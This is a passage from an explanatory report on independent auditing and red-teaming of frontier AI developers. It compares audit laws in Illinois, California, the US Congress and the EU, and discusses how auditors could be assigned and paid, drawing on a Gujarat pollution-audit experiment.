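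These findings don't fully answer the objection, because readers can't check them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. METR says the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks.

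That defence is stronger than most appeals to trade secrets, because the danger METR describes is that AI development is speeding up. But only Anthropic could decide what to withhold. METR did at least tell readers how much was missing. In its spring pilot, it had reported no unmarked redactions that were important to its conclusions, so comparing the two reports shows that its statements about redactions aren't a formality.

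The main result was also less awkward for Anthropic than it sounds, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast as before. An evaluator's willingness to publish unwelcome findings would be tested more if it found, a week before launch, that a flagship model was unsafe to release. The finding about the August risk report is better evidence of METR's willingness than the main result is.

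An evaluator that considers the terms too weak can refuse them. The company would then lose the benefit of the evaluator's name, but the public would lose whatever the evaluator might have found, and the company could hire someone less demanding. As a reader commented on METR's spring report, the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Refusal works better if many evaluators insist on the same minimum conditions, which is presumably why they wrote an open letter instead of negotiating alone.

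Transluce has accepted limited terms in the hope of better ones. The two organizations plan to follow the six-week pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, covering more OpenAI models and how test results affect decisions to release them, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce can decline if OpenAI offers less than it needs. By then, Transluce should have published a list of what it requested for the pilot and what OpenAI refused.

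## Audits required by law and the question of who pays

An embedded evaluator who dislikes the terms can only refuse them, because the developer doesn't have to let her in. Legislators have begun to change that. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The first audits are due in 2028. California has passed two laws on AI auditors, a bill in Congress would go further than either state, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers outside testing. Nearly all of these measures let the developer choose and pay its own assessor.

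### Audits and red teams

An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a standard, while a red team looks for ways to make a system fail. Suppose the company behind the pharmacy assistant has a written policy that outside testers will attack every new version for two weeks and engineers will repair any serious flaw before release. An auditor would ask for the testers' contracts, the list of flaws and the release dates. If the testers had only four days with the March version, the auditor would report a breach, however well the assistant worked. A red team might find that the assistant still describes forgery in film scripts, even if the company had followed its policy exactly.

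Auditing and red teaming overlap when an auditor runs her own tests to check a claim, such as that a filter stops 98% of attacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes this kind of testing in its definition of an audit. It also recommends that auditors examine information security, the company's internal use of its models and how managers make safety decisions, none of which a red team can observe by chatting with a model.

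American legislators have mostly chosen audits. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required third-party evaluations. That is compatible with the Illinois law if "evaluation" means testing a model, because the Illinois auditor has to check compliance but doesn't have to attack a model. An annual compliance audit doesn't give outside testers more time with a model, and they can be short of it. SecureBio reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but gave it four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary.

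### How the texts assign the roles

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has sponsors from both parties and has been pending before a House committee since July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Two California laws regulate the assessors. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", and *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) sets up a register of AI auditors. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

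| Text | Who chooses the assessor | What the assessor may see | Who receives the report | When it starts | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions | The developer; the state and the public get redacted copies | 1 January 2028, then yearly | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
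| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | The developer | The same, plus staff and systems | The developer; officials and the public get redacted copies | One year after enactment, then yearly | A fine of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act: continuing assessment of the very largest developers | The developer, from a list of licensed organisations | Unredacted materials, staff and systems | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months | One year after the first suitable licence | An assessor can lose its licence if models it verified prove unsafe |
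| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | Whatever the two sides agree | Assessors report to the state on their own methods | State criteria due by 1 January 2028; no duty to hire | An assessor can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Whoever hires the auditor | Whatever the company provides; the auditor must report gaps | The company audited | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register |
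| EU code of practice | The developer | Enough of the model and its documentation for the tests | The EU's AI Office, with the developer's own report | The AI Act's duties began in August 2025 | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026. NPR reports that it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices, which a company could fulfill with either an audit or a red team. The steps are voluntary, so no regulator can fine a company for doing nothing, and the company chooses the assessor and negotiates what the assessor may see and who reads the report.

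The EU code comes closest of these texts to requiring a red team. Companies that sign it agree to have independent outsiders test their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception may matter a lot because the field is so small. NPR describes outside evaluation as something the EU recommends but doesn't require, which is right for companies that haven't signed the code.

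Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require audits. Illinois also requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to publish how far they were involved in testing each new model. Illinois sets no minimum for outside testing, so a developer that uses one outside tester for three days could comply by disclosing that. California requires neither an audit nor a red team. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called the bill a "voluntary flexible framework". The bill gives companies one reason to hire an assessor, because a court can consider an audit as evidence, though not as conclusive proof, if somebody later sues over harm from the system.

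### What the auditor can see and tell

An Illinois auditor can read everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can require her to read it on its premises and forbid her to copy documents or take notes. These restrictions make sense when the documents describe how to steal a model, but they also mean she may have to write parts of her report from memory.

The Illinois General Assembly allows the developer to redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as it explains the character of each redaction. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, and if they request the auditor's report, the law entitles them only to a copy with the permitted redactions. The officials responsible for enforcement might therefore never read the full account of a serious breach that an auditor finds. The FRONTIER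 Act would instead require the developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form.

The FRONTIER Act would also require a more difficult assessment for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed organisation would judge whether their precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. It would have to weigh, for example, a possible cure for a disease against a small chance of a pandemic. Two honest assessors could easily disagree, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one.

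The bill discourages organisations from being too optimistic about the models they verify. An organisation loses its licence if those models turn out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the weakness, recommended an adequate remedy and seen the developer fail to carry it out. This gives it a reason to put warnings in writing. It may also be tempted to list every weakness it can think of, like the contestants who submitted jailbreaks in bulk, and leave officials to work out which ones matter.

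California's AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on independence. Illinois bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, while California's rule extends to any business, employment or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement. It also bars auditors from reviewing their own work, so the tester who helped redesign the pharmacy filter could keep testing it as a partner but couldn't audit it. An auditor can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, but the final law dropped an earlier draft's ban on taking one within 12 months after the audit.

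### Checking companies against their own promises

Developers write much of the standard that these audits hold them to. Illinois requires large developers to cover certain subjects in a safety framework, a document explaining how the company manages catastrophic risks, but leaves most of the content to them. The auditor then checks whether the company followed its framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so unrealistic standards don't fully explain the low scores.

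Independent oversight was largely absent from the frameworks. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero even on involving internal auditors, who are employees. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. The scores measure what companies put in writing, and some companies may do more in practice. The scores also predate the promises about embedded evaluators.

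An auditor can do little to check a promise to consult outsiders "as appropriate", because she would have to judge what was appropriate and the company could easily defend its decision. A developer that promises 20 days of outside testing and delivers 15 has broken its framework and, in Illinois, risks a fine, while a competitor that promises nothing and delivers two days has complied. Audits could therefore make companies more careful about what they promise but not about safety.

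Illinois limits this somewhat by making developers publish a justification when they materially change a framework. The FRONTIER Act would limit it more, because the Commerce Department would set and update minimum requirements for frameworks. An auditor could then hold every company to the same minimum.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report also needs to know how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would do some of the auditing.

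| Level | What it requires | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | An assessment mainly of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
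| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, and scrutiny of the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, the pharmacy company might give an auditor access to its assistant and a summary of its test results, and she would report on the assistant. At AAL-2, she would also read the original results, interview the engineers and look at how managers decided to release the assistant. At AAL-4, she would have to be able to tell whether the company had kept a second set of test results and shown her the better one.

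The Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly into any level. It is broader than a test of one system because it covers the company's internal controls, but the law gives the auditor a right to materials and doesn't mention interviews with staff. A company could meet every legal requirement and still deceive the auditor. Explaining the levels on the first page of an Illinois report would help, because readers may otherwise assume a signed audit rules out more than it does.

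The paper also points out that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. With only annual audits, the latest report could describe a model that the company replaced months earlier. The paper recommends that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions end. Periodic audits would continue for things that change slowly, such as management, and new releases or serious incidents would prompt extra reviews.

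### Factory auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, a state in western India, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an annual environmental audit to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

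The new system made four changes.

1. The experimenters assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, which was enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements had been accurate.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

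The factories in the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories where the pool paid them. This suggests that the old system made auditors less honest and that replacing them with better people wouldn't have been enough. The result fits the experiment with forensic psychologists, whose scores shifted towards the side they thought had hired them.

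Because the four changes were introduced together, the overall comparison can't show how much each contributed. A government that adopted the central pool but left out the repeat measurements might get much less improvement.

### What would work for AI

Central payment is the easiest feature to copy, since it works with any number of auditors. Random assignment is harder because it needs a pool of auditors to draw from. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has long assessed safety-critical systems, said that experts' careers will probably have crossed those of the people they assess. Rules as strict as California's could therefore disqualify many experts.

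A lottery doesn't need many entrants, however. If seven of ten qualified organisations have ties to the developer, a draw among the other three still prevents the developer from choosing its auditor. If only one remains, a public body could appoint it directly. A body that assigns auditors would also have to match them to the work, because a specialist in biological weapons may know little about training records.

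Changing auditors often exposes a developer's trade secrets to more people. If a different organisation audited the developer every year, five would know its secrets after five years, and each might audit a competitor next. Each would also spend much of its year learning how the company worked. A single three-year term that can't be renewed would be better, because fewer people would learn the secrets and the auditor would have no future contract to protect.

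Repeat measurements can be used to check AI audits when the thing measured is still available to test. The engineers in Gujarat could go back to the same chimney. An AI developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model and the original records so that a second team could repeat a sample of the tests. That team would need the same access, which increases the risk of leaks, although a government institute with security clearance could do the work. Organisers could also check auditors by planting flaws for them to find, as Anthropic did.

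Paying auditors for accuracy is the least promising feature, because nobody can measure whether an auditor was right that a framework is adequate against a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A bonus for being right does make sense for checkable claims, such as a report that a company gave its testers 14 days.

The factories also cleaned up because the regulator could act on honest reports. Illinois's law caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted a year could cost a developer $365 million.

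### Ways of paying

Having the developer pay has advantages. The company that creates the risk bears the cost, and it can hire an auditor without waiting for a government budget. Illinois, California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act all forbid payments that depend on the result, but an auditor could still lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Suppose an audit pays $2 million a year, and the auditor thinks a harsh report would lower her chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. If the honest report is a harsh one, writing it would cost her an expected $800,000, even though this year's fee is fixed.

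Repeat audits can offset that temptation only if the penalty for a false report is large. If a second team repeated one audit in five and always detected a false report, an auditor caught filing one would have to lose more than $4 million for honesty to be more profitable. For a small organisation, losing its licence might be enough. Removing the developer's power to renew the contract would be simpler.

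Donors can pay evaluators without asking the developer for anything, so their money is useful for research that a company would rather not fund. But donors can lose interest or have a stake in the result, and a state can't rely on donations to fund a compulsory annual audit. Evaluators that refuse a developer's money can also still have other ties to the company. NPR reports that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees.

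A government can pay for audits out of taxes and use its own inspectors, who can handle classified information and may have legal powers to demand records. But it has to compete with AI companies for experts, its budget may shrink after an election, and it may not want to embarrass its own country's developers. Public money makes most sense for work that only a state can do, such as comparing a model's answers with secret facts about weapons.

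A pooled levy would collect money from all the large developers and pay the auditors from a common fund, as in Gujarat. The Illinois General Assembly has already created part of such a system by requiring each large developer to pay its share of the state's costs of running the law, as estimated by the agency, plus any shortfall from earlier years. That money pays for administration, and each developer still hires its own auditor, but the state could collect the auditors' fees in the same way.

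Someone has to run the pool, set the fees and assign the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, with standards approved by the government. The proposal is modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. A levy provides most of that board's funding, but the companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so copying the system exactly would leave the main conflict of interest in place. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the industry.

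A levy also has weaknesses, because developers would share an interest in keeping it small and an auditor with a fixed fee can increase her profit by doing less work. It is still the best of the four options for compulsory audits, provided that an outside body assigns the auditors and has someone repeat part of their work. Developers should keep paying for red teams that help them repair their products, since they want to hear about flaws in that case, at least until the launch date is near.
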